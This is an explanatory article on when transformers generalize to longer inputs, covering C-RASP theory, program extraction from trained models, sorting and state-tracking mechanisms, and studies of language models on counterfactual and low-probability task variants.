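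Parity is outside C-RASP. A C-RASP program can check whether the number of a's exceeds 10 or equals the number of b's, but it has no operation for dividing a count by two. Yet parity is easy for a machine that reads one letter at a time, since it only has to store "even" or "odd" and switch whenever it reads an a. The theory therefore predicts that transformers will fail at a task that is simple by most other standards.

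But if the string contains only a's, the question becomes whether its length is even, and a program that can tell even positions from odd ones can answer it. So a transformer should generalize on this version if it has position codes, but not otherwise.

For copying, the prediction depends on whether any token occurs twice. To copy "k d p r", a transformer that has just written "d" can find the "d" in the original and write the token after it, "p". The attention heads that do this are called induction heads (a head is one of several parallel attention units in a layer), and a C-RASP program can do the same. In "k d p d r", however, "d" is followed once by "p" and once by "r", so the lookup doesn't determine which to write.

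Huang and colleagues prove that no C-RASP program can copy arbitrary strings. If you cut an input in half, such a program can process the second half using only a small number of counts from the first. A count of up to 1,000 takes about 10 binary digits to store, but a random string of 1,000 a's and b's takes 1,000. This limit doesn't affect strings without repeated symbols, which can't be longer than the alphabet. A similar argument shows that no C-RASP program can add numbers of any length.

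They tested the predictions by training small transformers on inputs of up to 50 tokens and testing them on inputs of up to 150. The tasks were eight algorithmic problems, including copying with and without repeats, and 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow a pattern. They had found C-RASP programs for 13 of the languages and proved that none exists for the other four. The models generalized on all 13 and failed on the other four, one of which requires only finding the last letter that isn't an e and checking whether it is a b.

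This is a good record for a theory that makes a definite prediction about each task. But the researchers adjusted the models' settings until the models performed well on lengths of up to 100, so a success means that a transformer can generalize with some settings, not that it usually will. This tuning also makes the failures more convincing, because the researchers gave the models several chances to succeed.

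### How much training would be enough?

The theorem guarantees success once the training inputs are long enough, and later work examined how long that is. Yang and colleagues proved that no algorithm can compute this length for C-RASP in general, even given the size of the program to be learned. Two programs can agree on all short strings and first differ on an extremely long one. The proof turns equations into programs so that finding a difference between the programs would mean finding a whole-number solution. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can always tell whether such a solution exists.

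A bound does exist for transformers that round all their numbers to a fixed precision, as real computers do, but it grows exponentially with the size of the program. The number 1,048,576 takes only 21 binary digits to write, so a program that checks for at least that many a's is short. But a learner that sees only shorter strings can't distinguish it from a program that always answers no. Yang and colleagues suggest that this is one reason why models in experiments only ever generalize partially. Models trained on lengths of up to 50 may handle 150, and some trained on 40 handle 500, but they get worse at long enough lengths.

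A variant of parity had seemed to contradict the theory. It requires a string to have an even number of a's, but no more than some limit, such as 16. C-RASP can express this by listing the allowed counts (0, 2, 4 and so on up to 16), so transformers should generalize to strings of any length, but they do badly even with moderate limits. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) explains this by the size of the program. The list gets longer as the limit rises, and the number of training strings guaranteed to be enough grows exponentially with the length of the list. Checking whether there are more than 16 a's takes one comparison, which means far fewer strings are enough.

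In experiments, models that had to check whether a string contained more than a given number of a's were at least 93.8% accurate on strings two to three times the training length, for all thresholds up to 64. On limited parity, accuracy fell as the limit rose, from near perfect with a limit of 4 a's to 93.1% with 8, 84.2% with 16 and 74.2% with 128.

The last figure, 74.2%, is no evidence that the model could tell odd from even on long strings. The right answer was yes for half of the strings, and half of the others had an even number of a's above the limit, so a model that checked only the limit would score at least 75%. With limits of 32 or more, the models also stopped reaching 100% on strings of the training length, so some of the difficulty is unrelated to generalizing to longer ones. The results fit Zetzsche and colleagues' explanation but don't prove it, because the bound gives a number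 of strings that is enough, which may be more than necessary.

*Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (Yang, Veseli and colleagues, 2026) makes the theory's predictions more complete. It gives an algorithm that decides, for any regular language, whether C-RASP can express it. A regular language is a pattern that a machine with a fixed number of states can check. In one example, the paper compares strings built from the blocks "ab" and "bbaa" with strings built from "ab" and "aabb". The two patterns look almost equally simple, but transformers generalize very differently on them, which earlier classifications could not explain.

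### Pretrained models and written-out steps

All these experiments used small transformers trained on a single task. In *Born a Transformer*, Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) asked whether the limits still apply to models already trained on huge amounts of text. They fine-tuned GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion parameters, on copying and on finding the token next to a given one. Training inputs had up to 100 tokens and test inputs up to 200, with random starting positions so that training covered every position code. Accuracy stayed perfect on all six tasks that C-RASP can express and fell on the four that it can't.

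They also tested larger models from 2024, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, without further training. These models copied strings with repeated tokens almost perfectly up to 50 tokens, a length that was surely common in their training data. The researchers then had them copy meaningless paragraphs of about 500 tokens. In copies of roughly the right length, each stretch of errors almost always began at an ambiguous token, one followed by different tokens in different places.

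This result is more specific than a fall in accuracy, because we would expect it if the models copy by looking up the previous token. Its strength as evidence depends on how common ambiguous tokens are. If nine tokens in ten were ambiguous, most errors would start at one anyway. Disabling the induction heads also supports this account, because it badly damaged the models' ability to copy strings without repeats but had little effect on copying them backwards.

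The theory does not predict some of the larger models' failures. For instance, these models were poor at finding the token that follows the first occurrence of another token, although C-RASP can express this task. After further training, GPT-2 could do it on inputs twice as long as those it had been further trained on. The larger models' difficulty therefore probably came from what they had learned in pretraining, not from a limit on what transformers can learn.

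Writing out intermediate steps can let a model solve a task it otherwise couldn't, but only if the steps are in a suitable format. In *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues, 2026), transformers learned to solve parity by writing "even, odd, even, odd" until they had written one more word than there were 1s in the input. For the input 1101, the model writes four words, and the last one, "odd", is the answer. This replaces a test of divisibility by two with a comparison between the number of words written and the number of 1s, which C-RASP can make. The best training runs generalized from inputs of length 30 to inputs of length 60, while models that learned a more ordinary format failed.

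Labels help with copying and lookup. Kraus and colleagues gave each item in the input its own marker, so that the model could refer to it unambiguously even if the same content appeared elsewhere. On a task that requires tracking the order of five objects through many rearrangements, these markers let the model generalize to 1.7 times the training length. They work like the place labels that Nogueira and others had attached to digits. A model's failure on long inputs may therefore depend on the notation as much as on the task.

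### What a length failure shows

A model that fails on long inputs lacks a reliable procedure for those inputs in that notation. Someone deciding whether to use it to copy a 500-token string may not need to know more than that. But the failure doesn't show that the model used a shortcut on short inputs, because a general procedure would also fail if its position codes were untrained at longer lengths, its attention were spread over too many tokens, or its steps were unreliable.

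How much we can learn about a particular model from its failure also depends on the task. Transformers generally fail to extend parity to longer strings, so failing at it barely distinguishes one transformer from another. C-RASP can express the task of judging whether a string has more a's than b's, and other transformers learn it easily. If a transformer fails at this task on longer strings, the first place to look for the cause is its training.

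Success on long inputs also leaves the mechanism uncertain. Liang and colleagues trained looped transformers on a chain of calculations in which each step multiplies the running value by a new number, adds 1 and keeps the remainder after division by 50. Some models gave correct answers for longer chains than any in training, although the researchers could barely detect the early running values inside them. A model doesn't always need those values. If the next multiplier is 10, for example, running values of 3 and 8 both lead to 31. Correct answers alone don't show whether a trained model worked through every step, but researchers can sometimes find out by extracting a program from it.

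## Do models that handle longer inputs compute differently inside?

According to the RASP-L conjecture, transformers tend to handle longer inputs on tasks that a short program can solve at every length. But even when such a program exists, a trained model might reach the same answers by a method too complicated to write as a short program. To find out, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, translated small trained transformers into programs and then deleted as much of each program as they could without changing its answers.

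### Turning a trained model into a program

D-RASP is a language with one operation for each kind of step in a transformer. "Select" computes how strongly each position attends to each earlier one, and "aggregate" uses those strengths as weights to take an average. An element-wise operation transforms the numbers at each position separately. "Project" turns numbers into scores for the possible next tokens.

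A transformer adds the output of every component into a single list of numbers for each token, which mixes information about tokens with information about positions. The translation separates the two by creating a variable for every route that information can take through the layers. A variable that carries token information has one entry for each token in the vocabulary, so a person can read it.

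Layer normalization, one step of the transformer, doesn't fit this scheme because it rescales each list of numbers by an amount that depends on the list itself. Huang and colleagues replace it with a fixed rescaling. They prove that if this replacement doesn't change a model's outputs, the translated program reproduces them exactly.

The full program is usually too long to read, because the number of routes grows exponentially with the number of layers. For the task of finding the most frequent letter in a string, the program has 56 lines for a one-layer model and 16,201,616 for a four-layer model. The researchers shorten it by causal pruning, in which they replace an input to an operation with a constant that carries no information about the text. If the model's outputs barely change, they can delete that input. A training procedure tests many connections at once, in stages, so they never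 have to write out the full program. They then try to replace the remaining tables of learned numbers with simple ones that mean, for example, "the same token" or "one position earlier".

Pruning reduced both of the programs for the most frequent letter to the same three lines:

1. Average the token variable over all positions so far, giving each position equal weight.
2. Use the averages as the scores for the next token.
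3. Turn the scores into probabilities.

If we ignore the start and end markers, the averages for the string "b a b c b" are 0.6 for b and 0.2 each for a and c, so the program answers b. Nothing in the program depends on the length of the string.

Huang and colleagues count an extraction as successful if the program gives the same answer as the model on at least 90% of inputs. If an answer has several tokens, every token must match. The program has to match the model's answer rather than the correct one, so it also has to reproduce most of the model's mistakes.

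For each task, researchers trained models on inputs of up to 50 tokens, tested them on inputs of 51 to 150, and kept the model that generalized best.

| Tasks | Number of tasks | Program extracted |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic, model generalized | 8 | 8 |
| Algorithmic, model did not generalize | 3 | 0 |
| Formal language, model generalized | 14 | 9 |
| Formal language, model did not generalize | 3 | 0 |

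The three algorithmic failures were parity, binary addition and copying strings with repeated tokens, all outside C-RASP. The tasks without a program may simply be harder, so comparing models trained on the same task better isolates the effect of the model. On copying strings without repeats, a two-layer model was 99% accurate at 101 to 150 tokens, and its program was the induction-head lookup that the theory predicts. A four-layer model was also perfect on inputs of up to 50 tokens but got nothing right above 100, and the method could not extract a program from it.

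The extracted programs were also fairly stable. Extraction produced the same program from all ten models trained on the most-frequent-letter task with different random starting weights, although pruning left seven different patterns of connections. Different parts of a network can evidently carry out the same procedure, so two circuits that look different may implement the same mechanism.

### What does a failed extraction show?

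Successfully extracting a program from a model is good evidence about the mechanism, because the program consists of the model's own parts and its answers match the model's. Failure is much weaker evidence, because the method can fail even when a short program exists.

Five of the formal-language models were 100% accurate at 101 to 150 tokens, but the fixed rescaling changed too many of their answers for the extraction to go ahead. One of the five had learned to check brackets nested at most three deep. The method did extract programs for maximum depths of 2, 4 and 12, all of which compare the numbers of opening and closing brackets. The model for depth 3 may well do something similar in a way that depends more on layer normalization.

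The 90% criterion also makes extraction harder for models that don't generalize. The matching test used inputs of up to 150 tokens, so on most tasks about two-thirds of the inputs were longer than any in training. If a model gives erratic answers on these longer inputs, a program has to reproduce them to pass. A short program could match the model exactly on inputs of up to 50 tokens and still fail the test.

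Huang and colleagues checked this with six models that were nearly perfect up to 50 tokens and did badly on the longest inputs. When they required a match only up to 50 tokens, they could decompile three of them. These three seem to follow a compact procedure on short inputs but not on long ones. They still couldn't decompile the other three. Those models' computation may be tangled even where their answers are right, or the method may be unable to express it.

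Conversely, some models that fail on longer inputs still yield programs. The researchers trained ten models with different starting weights to find the more common digit in each of three interleaved strings of 0s and 1s. None reached 90% accuracy on inputs longer than 100 tokens, but two yielded programs. So models that generalize are more likely to contain a short program that this method can find, but neither property guarantees the other.

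In one case, the failed extraction is a reason to doubt a perfect score. The model was 100% accurate up to 150 tokens on a language that C-RASP can't express, which consists of strings of 0s, 1s and 2s in which the last digit other than 2 is a 0. Huang and colleagues suggest that their test was too easy because they hadn't built any especially hard strings. For instance, if a 0 or 1 usually appears among the last few digits, a model can do well without being able to look back past a long run of 2s.

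### Two ways to sort a list

One of the extracted programs sorts numbers with a single attention layer. At each step it attends to numbers larger than the one it has just written, and most strongly to the smallest of them. If it has just written 9 and the input contains 10, 15 and 4, it attends mostly to 10. All ten models that Huang and colleagues trained with this design generalized to longer lists.

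However, *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues, October 2026) found, on a similar task, that models can sort equally well at the training length but work differently inside. The researchers trained two-layer transformers with one attention head per layer to sort 16 different numbers, drawn from 1 to 256 in most experiments. They left out position codes, so untrained codes could not cause failures on longer lists. Each model saw the training data in the same order, and only the random starting weights varied. Every model learned to sort lists of 16 perfectly.

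The researchers then ablated the second attention layer. Nearly all the models either kept sorting perfectly or got almost no lists right. Gatmiry and colleagues call the models that don't need the second layer single-stage and those that do two-stage. On lists longer than 16 items, the two-stage models remained almost perfect and the single-stage models failed.

The difference comes from how close together the numbers are. If a list has K different numbers from 1 to N, the average gap between neighbors in the sorted list is:

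average gap = (N + 1) / (K + 1)

With numbers up to 256, the average gap is about 15 for a list of 16, about 4 for a list of 64, and exactly 1 for a list of all 256, so longer lists require finer distinctions. At the training length, the attention layer in single-stage models gives appreciable weight to about 3.6 numbers at each step, compared with about 1.5 for either attention layer in two-stage models. Later parts of a single-stage model then have to pick the right number from this group. At eight times the training length, the group grows to 8.7 numbers, compared with 3.1 for the first attention layer in two-stage models.

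This explanation predicts that single-stage models will fail on short lists too if the numbers are close enough together. A shuffled list of the numbers from 101 to 116 is no longer than the training lists, but every gap in it is 1. Gatmiry and colleagues found that two-stage models sort such runs correctly and single-stage models don't. Random training lists almost never contain these runs; for lists of 32 numbers, a complete run should come up about once in 10³⁹ lists. Single-stage models trained on lists of that length chose the right next number in 89% of steps on a complete run. If errors at different steps were independent, the models would get all 31 steps right only about 3% of the time.

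A researcher could therefore tell the two kinds of model apart from their answers alone, using a list of 16 numbers. The test also helps identify the cause of the failure on longer lists, because length and crowding normally increase together, but the consecutive runs increase only crowding.

Crowding may also explain why Huang and colleagues' one-layer sorters generalized. Their training lists had up to 50 numbers from a range of about 150, so the average gap in the longest lists was about 3 and neighboring numbers often differed by 1. Gatmiry and colleagues saw the same effect with longer training lists, as single-stage models trained on 64 numbers out of 256 could sort complete runs. But the longer lists contained few large gaps, and models trained on them began to fail at smaller gaps than models trained on shorter lists did.

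### How the second layer helps

Two-stage models rely mainly on the first attention layer when the gap is small and on the second when it is large. After the researchers removed the second layer, most of these models still found the next number perfectly when the gap was 1, but not when it was large. The researchers also forced each layer to attend to a wrong number and checked whether the model then gave that number as its answer. When the gap was large, redirecting the second layer almost always produced the wrong number they had chosen. Redirecting the first layer's direct influence on the answer had almost no effect once the gap reached 20.

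For gaps of intermediate size, Gatmiry and colleagues think the first layer gives the second a rough upper limit on where to search. In one experiment, the model had just written 250, and the researchers chose which number the first layer attended to. The second layer then usually attended most to a number between 250 and the chosen one. But when they chose a number far above 250, the second layer's attention never went much beyond 300. The evidence supports the idea that the first layer passes some kind of hint to the second, but the researchers present the hint's role in generalization as a hypothesis.

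Sorting long lists doesn't require a second attention layer. When Gatmiry and colleagues gave each layer two heads instead of one, every model in one set of runs was single-stage, yet all of them generalized. Models with only one layer also generalized, provided it had two heads. Among one-head models trained on lists of 16 numbers, using the second layer is therefore a good sign of generalization, but the two aren't the same thing. The sign is less reliable when these models are trained on shorter lists. After training on lists of four numbers, some two-stage models generalized much further than others, and none generalized perfectly.

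The researchers could also control which kind of model they got by changing the size of the starting weights. When both layers started with random weights of the same typical size, 26 of 100 models became two-stage. When the second layer's weights started 30% larger, all of them did, and when the first layer's weights started 20% larger, none did. You therefore can't tell from accuracy at the training length which kind of model training has produced.

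### Minimum-finding, coins and chains of facts

Gatmiry and colleagues also trained the same kind of transformer to find the smallest number in a list, using lists of 16 numbers between 1 and 4,096 and this time allowing repeats. Some models again needed their second attention layer and others did not. The single-stage models did better on longer lists, the reverse of the sorting result, even though finding the smallest number is the first step of sorting.

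Two-stage models get worse when many numbers are close to the minimum, which happens more often as lists get longer. Single-stage models do better on these lists but have more trouble with repeated numbers. The researchers suggest that repeats are hard because many copies of a wrong number can together draw more attention than the right one, much as irrelevant tokens do in a long input. To outweigh 100 copies of the next smallest number, the minimum's attention score has to be at least 4.6 points higher than theirs. An extra layer may help produce that margin, which would explain why two-stage models do better on some lists with repeats. But on longer lists, this advantage matters less than their weakness when many numbers are close to the minimum.

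The third task was making change by always using the largest coin that fits. With coins of 1, 4 and 9 and a target of 14, the model has to write the remainders 5, 1 and 0. As in sorting, models that relied more on their second attention layer tended to generalize to larger sets of coins, but the relationship was weaker and the models didn't divide cleanly into two kinds.

In minimum-finding, unlike in sorting, models that handle long inputs usually don't use both layers. In both tasks, though, a model fails on longer inputs if the cases it handles badly become more common as inputs grow. To apply this rule, a researcher has to know which cases a particular model handles badly, and these can differ between models with the same score at the training length.

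Two models can also both generalize to longer inputs but compute differently. Liang and colleagues compared two designs of looped transformer on their chains of relations between facts, and both could handle inputs somewhat longer than any in training. One design keeps a record of its current place in the chain at the position where it will later give the answer, and its attention moves along the list of relations. In the other, each relation's position receives the result of the previous step and passes its own result on, so the record moves through the input.

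The researchers confirmed this by patching. In the design with the moving result, they replaced the internal state at the fifth relation with one from a chain that had the same relations but a different starting point. In 73% of cases on 14-step chains, the model's final answer changed to the one the replacement implied. In the other design, replacing the state at the answer position made the model apply its next relation to the other chain's item. The two models keep their intermediate results in different places, which could not be seen from a graph of accuracy against length.

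### Two ways to track an arrangement

In these examples, researchers found the difference by examining the models' internals, though a well-chosen test could have shown it afterwards. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) studies a case where the wrong answers clearly indicate the mechanism. Models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families had to track three or five objects through up to 100 rearrangements and give the current order after each one.

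A model could do this by applying the rearrangements one at a time, but if each step took a layer, 100 steps would take 100 layers. Combining neighboring rearrangements first takes fewer layers. For example, "swap the first two objects" followed by "swap the last two" is equivalent to a single rearrangement. If each layer combines pairs of neighboring groups, three layers can cover 8 rearrangements and seven can cover 128. Li and colleagues call this the associative algorithm.

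The other method they found, the parity-associative algorithm, begins with parity. Any rearrangement can be made by swapping two objects at a time, and the number of swaps is always odd or always even for a given rearrangement. Three objects have six possible orders, three of which take an even number of swaps to reach and three an odd number. A model can therefore rule out half of the possible orders by checking whether the sequence contains an odd or even number of odd rearrangements. The model does this in its early layers and works out the rest of the answer by combining neighboring groups.

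Li and colleagues listed four candidate algorithms in advance and worked out what each should look like inside a model. They then trained probes, small programs that each read one piece of information from a model's internal numbers. In some models, a probe could read the parity from early layers. At that stage, a probe for the full order of three objects gave the correct order a probability of about one-third, as it should if the model has ruled out only the three orders with the wrong parity. In other models, no probe could read the parity before the last layer, and in some of these, no probe could read it there either. Patching divided the models into the same two groups. The researchers found no evidence that any model applied the rearrangements one at a time.

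The two groups also made different errors. Li and colleagues recorded the length at which each model's accuracy fell below 98%, both for the exact order and for its parity alone. In associative models, both accuracies fell below 98% at the same length. In parity-associative models, accuracy on parity held up to longer lengths than accuracy on the exact order. Between those two lengths, most of a parity-associative model's wrong orders had the right parity.

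We can estimate how strongly errors with the right parity favor a parity-associative model over an associative one. Three objects have five wrong orders, two of which have the right parity. If an associative model chose among the wrong orders at random, 40% of its errors would have the right parity. If nearly all of a parity-associative model's errors do, its errors are about 2.5 times as likely to have the right parity. Ten independent errors with the right parity would then multiply the odds in favor of the parity-associative model by about 9,500.

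The associative models generally handled longer sequences than the models that used the parity trick. In the parity models, parity was the part of the answer that stayed correct longest. The method for working out the rest failed earlier, and Li and colleagues describe it as brittle and perhaps dependent on memorization. A model can thus combine a shortcut with a more general procedure and break down in the more general part.

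As with sorting, success at the training length doesn't show which algorithm a model learned. In one experiment, researchers trained five models on gradually longer sequences. Once training reached 25 rearrangements, all five were perfect at that length, but only the ones that learned the associative algorithm could already handle 50. In other runs, changing only the order of the training examples could change which algorithm a model learned. Training on another task first could also change it. Models that first learned to predict only the parity went on to use the parity-associative algorithm.

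The error patterns appeared early in training and were so regular that Li and colleagues used them to classify models in later experiments, without repeating the full internal analysis each time. Inferring the mechanism from failures worked here, but it depended on first examining the internals of similar models and finding that the errors matched the mechanisms there. The researchers also stress that a model using the associative algorithm must show the associative patterns internally, but a model that shows them might be doing something more complicated.

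Models that learn from ordinary text may not develop the same two algorithms. Li and colleagues' models saw the correct order after every rearrangement in training, but a story or a computer program usually reveals the current state only now and then. In *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) rewrote the task as code with occasional print commands that reveal the state. Transformers failed at this version, while some linear recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and update a running summary, did well.

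## What does failure under changed rules show?

Researchers usually don't know exactly which inputs a commercial model has seen, but they can make a task less familiar by changing one of its usual rules. For example, a model that adds by a general procedure should also be able to add in base 9, while a model that mostly remembers base-10 answers should not.

In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu, Qiu and colleagues created such counterfactual variants of 11 tasks and tested four models, including OpenAI's GPT-4, on them. For addition, they told the model that the numbers were in base 9. For programming, they invented a language that matches Python except that it numbers list items from 1 instead of 0. Item 4 of "qrstu" is "u" in Python but "t" in the invented language. For chess, they swapped the starting positions of the knights and bishops and asked whether a four-move opening was legal.

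A model could fail these tasks just because it ignored or misread the new rule. Wu and colleagues therefore added a comprehension check, a simpler question that depends on the same rule. For base 9, they asked for the number after a given one (after 28 comes 30), and for chess, they asked where the knights and bishops start. The table gives GPT-4's accuracy when prompted to think step by step.

| Task and changed rule | Usual rule | Changed rule | Comprehension check |
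|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition, in base 9 | 98.2% | 38.6% | 90.0% |
| Predicting a program's output, counting from 1 | 73.5% | 24.8% | 90.9% |
| Judging chess openings, knights and bishops swapped | 87.8% | 53.6% | 100% |

These figures are dated, but they show how to reason about such a gap. If GPT-4 could only recite base-10 sums, it should have failed almost completely in base 9. Anthropic's Claude failed this way when it answered directly, scoring 99.8% in base 10 and 0.2% in base 9, though it also failed more than half of the base-9 comprehension checks, so it may not have understood the base. If GPT-4 had a procedure that worked equally well in any base, its two scores should have been about the same. Its base-9 score of 38.6% falls between these two outcomes, and Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting can coexist in one model.

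GPT-4's chess performance looks more like pure recall. Half of the openings were legal, so its 53.6% accuracy in judging their legality is barely better than guessing, although it always gave the pieces' starting positions correctly.

### What might be mixed in a mixture

Familiarity with the base clearly affected how well GPT-4 added numbers. When it answered without writing out steps, it got 82.3% of sums right in base 8 and 63.0% in base 16, both common in computing. It got only 23.4% right in base 9 and 38.4% in base 11, which are closer to base 10 but rarer.

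It is less clear what GPT-4 was recalling. When Wu and colleagues increased the length of the numbers from two digits to four, accuracy fell from 98.2% to 83.4% in base 10 and from 38.6% to 14.6% in base 9. They see the smaller drop in base 10 as a sign of memorization, since a remembered answer is no harder to produce when the sum is longer. However, there are 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers, so GPT-4 can hardly have remembered most of the answers.

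An unreliable procedure could also explain the steeper fall in base 9. If GPT-4 got each column right 62% of the time, it would get 38% of two-digit sums and 15% of four-digit sums right, close to the actual figures. The fit is worse for three-digit sums, where it would get 24% right but actually got 32%. In base 10, GPT-4 may have remembered only small facts like 7 + 6 = 13, which a general procedure also needs. A child who understands carrying would also have to learn a new addition table for base 9.

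With 16 worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4 reached 88.4% in base 9 and 99.9% in base 10, closing much of the gap between the two bases. Most of its failures without examples were therefore not due to a fixed inability, although the examples may have taught it part of the method.

A model can also do the familiar task and then adjust the result. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) looked inside models that had seen examples of "off-by-one addition", such as 1 + 1 = 3 and 2 + 2 = 5. The models seem to work out the ordinary sum and then add 1, a step they pick up from the examples.

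The paper also discusses an earlier suggestion that models do base-8 addition by adding 22 to the ordinary sum. This works when both columns carry. For example, 57 + 46 is 103 in base 10 and 125 in base 8. But when only the units column carries, the model should add 2 instead. 15 + 16 is 31 in base 10 and 33 in base 8, but a model using the shortcut would answer 53. That error would be much better evidence for the shortcut than a low score in base 8.

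Changed rules can make a task harder for reasons unrelated to memory, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. For instance, sums in base 9 have slightly more digits on average than in base 10. A musician asked for a note of a tune in an unusual key may recall the note in the original key and then transpose it, which adds a step. A gap in performance between two versions is therefore clear evidence of recall only if the versions are otherwise equally hard.

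### Predicting errors from the training

Wu and colleagues chose their variants to be less common than the originals, but they didn't measure how common each one was. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, asked which errors a model should make because it learned by predicting the next word. ("Autoregression" is the technical name for this kind of prediction.)

One of their tasks was the shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "How" becomes "Ipx". To decode a message, a model needs the output that is most probable given the input. By Bayes' rule, this is the output with the highest value of:

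P(input | output) × P(output)

The second factor is how probable the output is as text. Each coded message has only one correct decoding, so this shouldn't matter. But if a model decodes imperfectly, several outputs remain possible, and the one that is more probable as text has an advantage. Suppose the coded letters make "owl" 20 times as likely as "own", but "own" is 1,000 times as likely as "owl" after "building a bridge of their". The model should then be 50 times as likely to output "own" as "owl".

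McCoy and colleagues therefore predicted that models would do better when the correct answer was probable text, even on tasks where probability is irrelevant. They also predicted better results on tasks common in the training text than on rare tasks of equal complexity.

Both predictions held. GPT-4 correctly decoded 51% of messages with a shift of 13 when the answer was an ordinary sentence and 13% when it was a jumble of words. The researchers then compared all 25 possible shifts, using ordinary sentences. In a large sample of web text, the most common shifts were 1, 3 and 13. A shift of 1 is the simplest example, Julius Caesar used 3, and people on internet forums use 13 to hide spoilers. GPT-4 got 82% right with a shift of 1, 76% with 3, at least 50% with 13, and less than 3% with every other shift.

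GPT-4 succeeded at shifts of 1 and 3 but got only 2% right at a shift of 2. A model that could move letters back by any given number would not have this gap. GPT-4 had probably learned a separate set of letter substitutions for each common shift, at least for use when it answered directly. McCoy and colleagues deliberately used simple prompts, and they claim only that some tasks are harder for models than others, not that models can't do them.

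### Why a prediction made in advance is stronger evidence

There are 2,300 ways to choose three shifts out of 25, so if GPT-4's success had nothing to do with how common a shift is, the three most common shifts would be its three best only about 1 time in 2,300. Someone who saw the results first, though, could have found a pattern in almost any three numbers, such as the fact that these three are all odd.

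Bayes' rule uses how probable an explanation makes a result, not the date of the prediction. An explanation that its author could have adjusted to fit many other results doesn't make this one very probable. McCoy and colleagues' explanation used counts from web text, which they couldn't adjust to fit GPT-4's answers. It also differed from an obvious rival, that larger shifts are harder because they involve more counting. The rival predicts that GPT-4 would do better with a shift of 2 than with 3 or 13.

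The theory didn't predict every result correctly. A shift of 13 was by far the most common in the web text, but GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training text may have contained a different mix of documents. This is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results.

They also predicted which tasks would show no gap. Web text mentions alphabetical order about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, and GPT-4 sorted words correctly 80% of the time in alphabetical order and 32% in reverse. Mentions of ascending and descending order are about equally common, and GPT-4 sorted numbers correctly 82% of the time in ascending order and 80% in descending order, so reversing the order was not in itself the problem.

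The most specific prediction was that when the models made mistakes, they would replace unlikely words with likely ones. The researchers changed one word in each ordinary sentence to a similar but unlikely one and encoded the result with a shift of 13. One sentence became "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?", and GPT-4 decoded the last word as "own". Both GPT-4 and its predecessor GPT-3.5 produced the original sentence more often than the altered one, which was the correct answer.

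GPT-4 must have decoded most of the letters to get so close, so these errors don't show that it lacked a way to decode a shift of 13. A person reading smudged handwriting might make the same mistake. With a shift of 10, its errors were different. It answered one message with the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech, which was unrelated to the message. When a model can barely decode the input, its answer depends almost entirely on which text is probable.

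### Reasoning models on the same tasks

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of these tests on a preview version of o1, an early OpenAI model trained to work through a problem in writing before answering. It did nearly as well on rare versions of tasks as on common ones. It correctly formed an acronym from the second letters of a list of words 99.9% of the time, compared with 100% for first letters. GPT-4 had scored 3% for second letters and 76% for first letters.

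o1's accuracy still depended on the probability of the answer. On shift ciphers, it rose from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. The gap between common and rare tasks also came back when the items were harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 was better at sorting the list in alphabetical order than in reverse. It decoded ordinary sentences about equally well with shifts of 12 and 13, but it decoded less probable sentences better with 13, the more common shift.

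OpenAI hid o1's written reasoning but reported its length in tokens. For ciphers and acronyms, o1 used far more tokens on the rare version than on the common one, even though its accuracy was nearly the same. This is similar to using people's reaction times to find differences that their answers don't show. For the other three pairs of tasks, o1 used almost the same number of tokens on both versions, so rare tasks didn't always take more tokens.

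### The dispute over letter strings

A model's drop in accuracy under a changed rule is weaker evidence that it relies on recall if people also find the changed rule harder. One dispute, about letter-string analogies, includes data from people on the same puzzles. In a typical puzzle, a b c d changes to a b c e, and the solver has to change i j k l in the same way. Most people answer i j k m. In 2023, Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 did better than university students on most kinds of these puzzles, and concluded that it could reason by analogy.

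In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) suspected that the models depended on the familiar alphabet, so they gave people and GPT models a made-up alphabet with each puzzle. Some alphabets had 2 to 20 letters out of place, and others consisted of symbols. On the simplest puzzles, people's accuracy stayed roughly level across the alphabets, but the models' accuracy fell sharply, especially with symbols. Averaged over all the alphabets, people got 75.4% right and GPT-4 got 45.2%.

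GPT-4 seemed to understand the new alphabets. It was always right when asked directly for the next letter, and it was right 97% of the time when asked for the previous letter, even with letters out of place. It could evidently find the relation the puzzles needed but often failed to use it to solve them. The comparison with people is less informative on harder puzzles, such as ones with doubled or reversed letters, because people did badly too. On puzzles with one such complication, people got 35.8% right and GPT-4 got 27.1%.

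Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that a shuffled alphabet requires the solver to count letter positions, which language models are bad at. They let GPT-4 write and run code, which it mostly used to look up positions. It then did about as well as people on the same puzzles, and much better than it did without code.

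One group of errors supports their explanation. In ten puzzles, GPT-4 had to extend a sequence by skipping a letter. In nine of them it didn't use code to measure the gap, assumed the next letter was the right one, and got the answer wrong. In the tenth it measured the gap and got the answer right.

But the overall comparison doesn't isolate counting, because Webb and colleagues changed two things at once. They told GPT-4 without code to give only the answer, while GPT-4 with code could write out its reasoning first. The reasoning might have produced much of the recovery by itself. To separate the two, they would have needed to test GPT-4 with written reasoning but no code.

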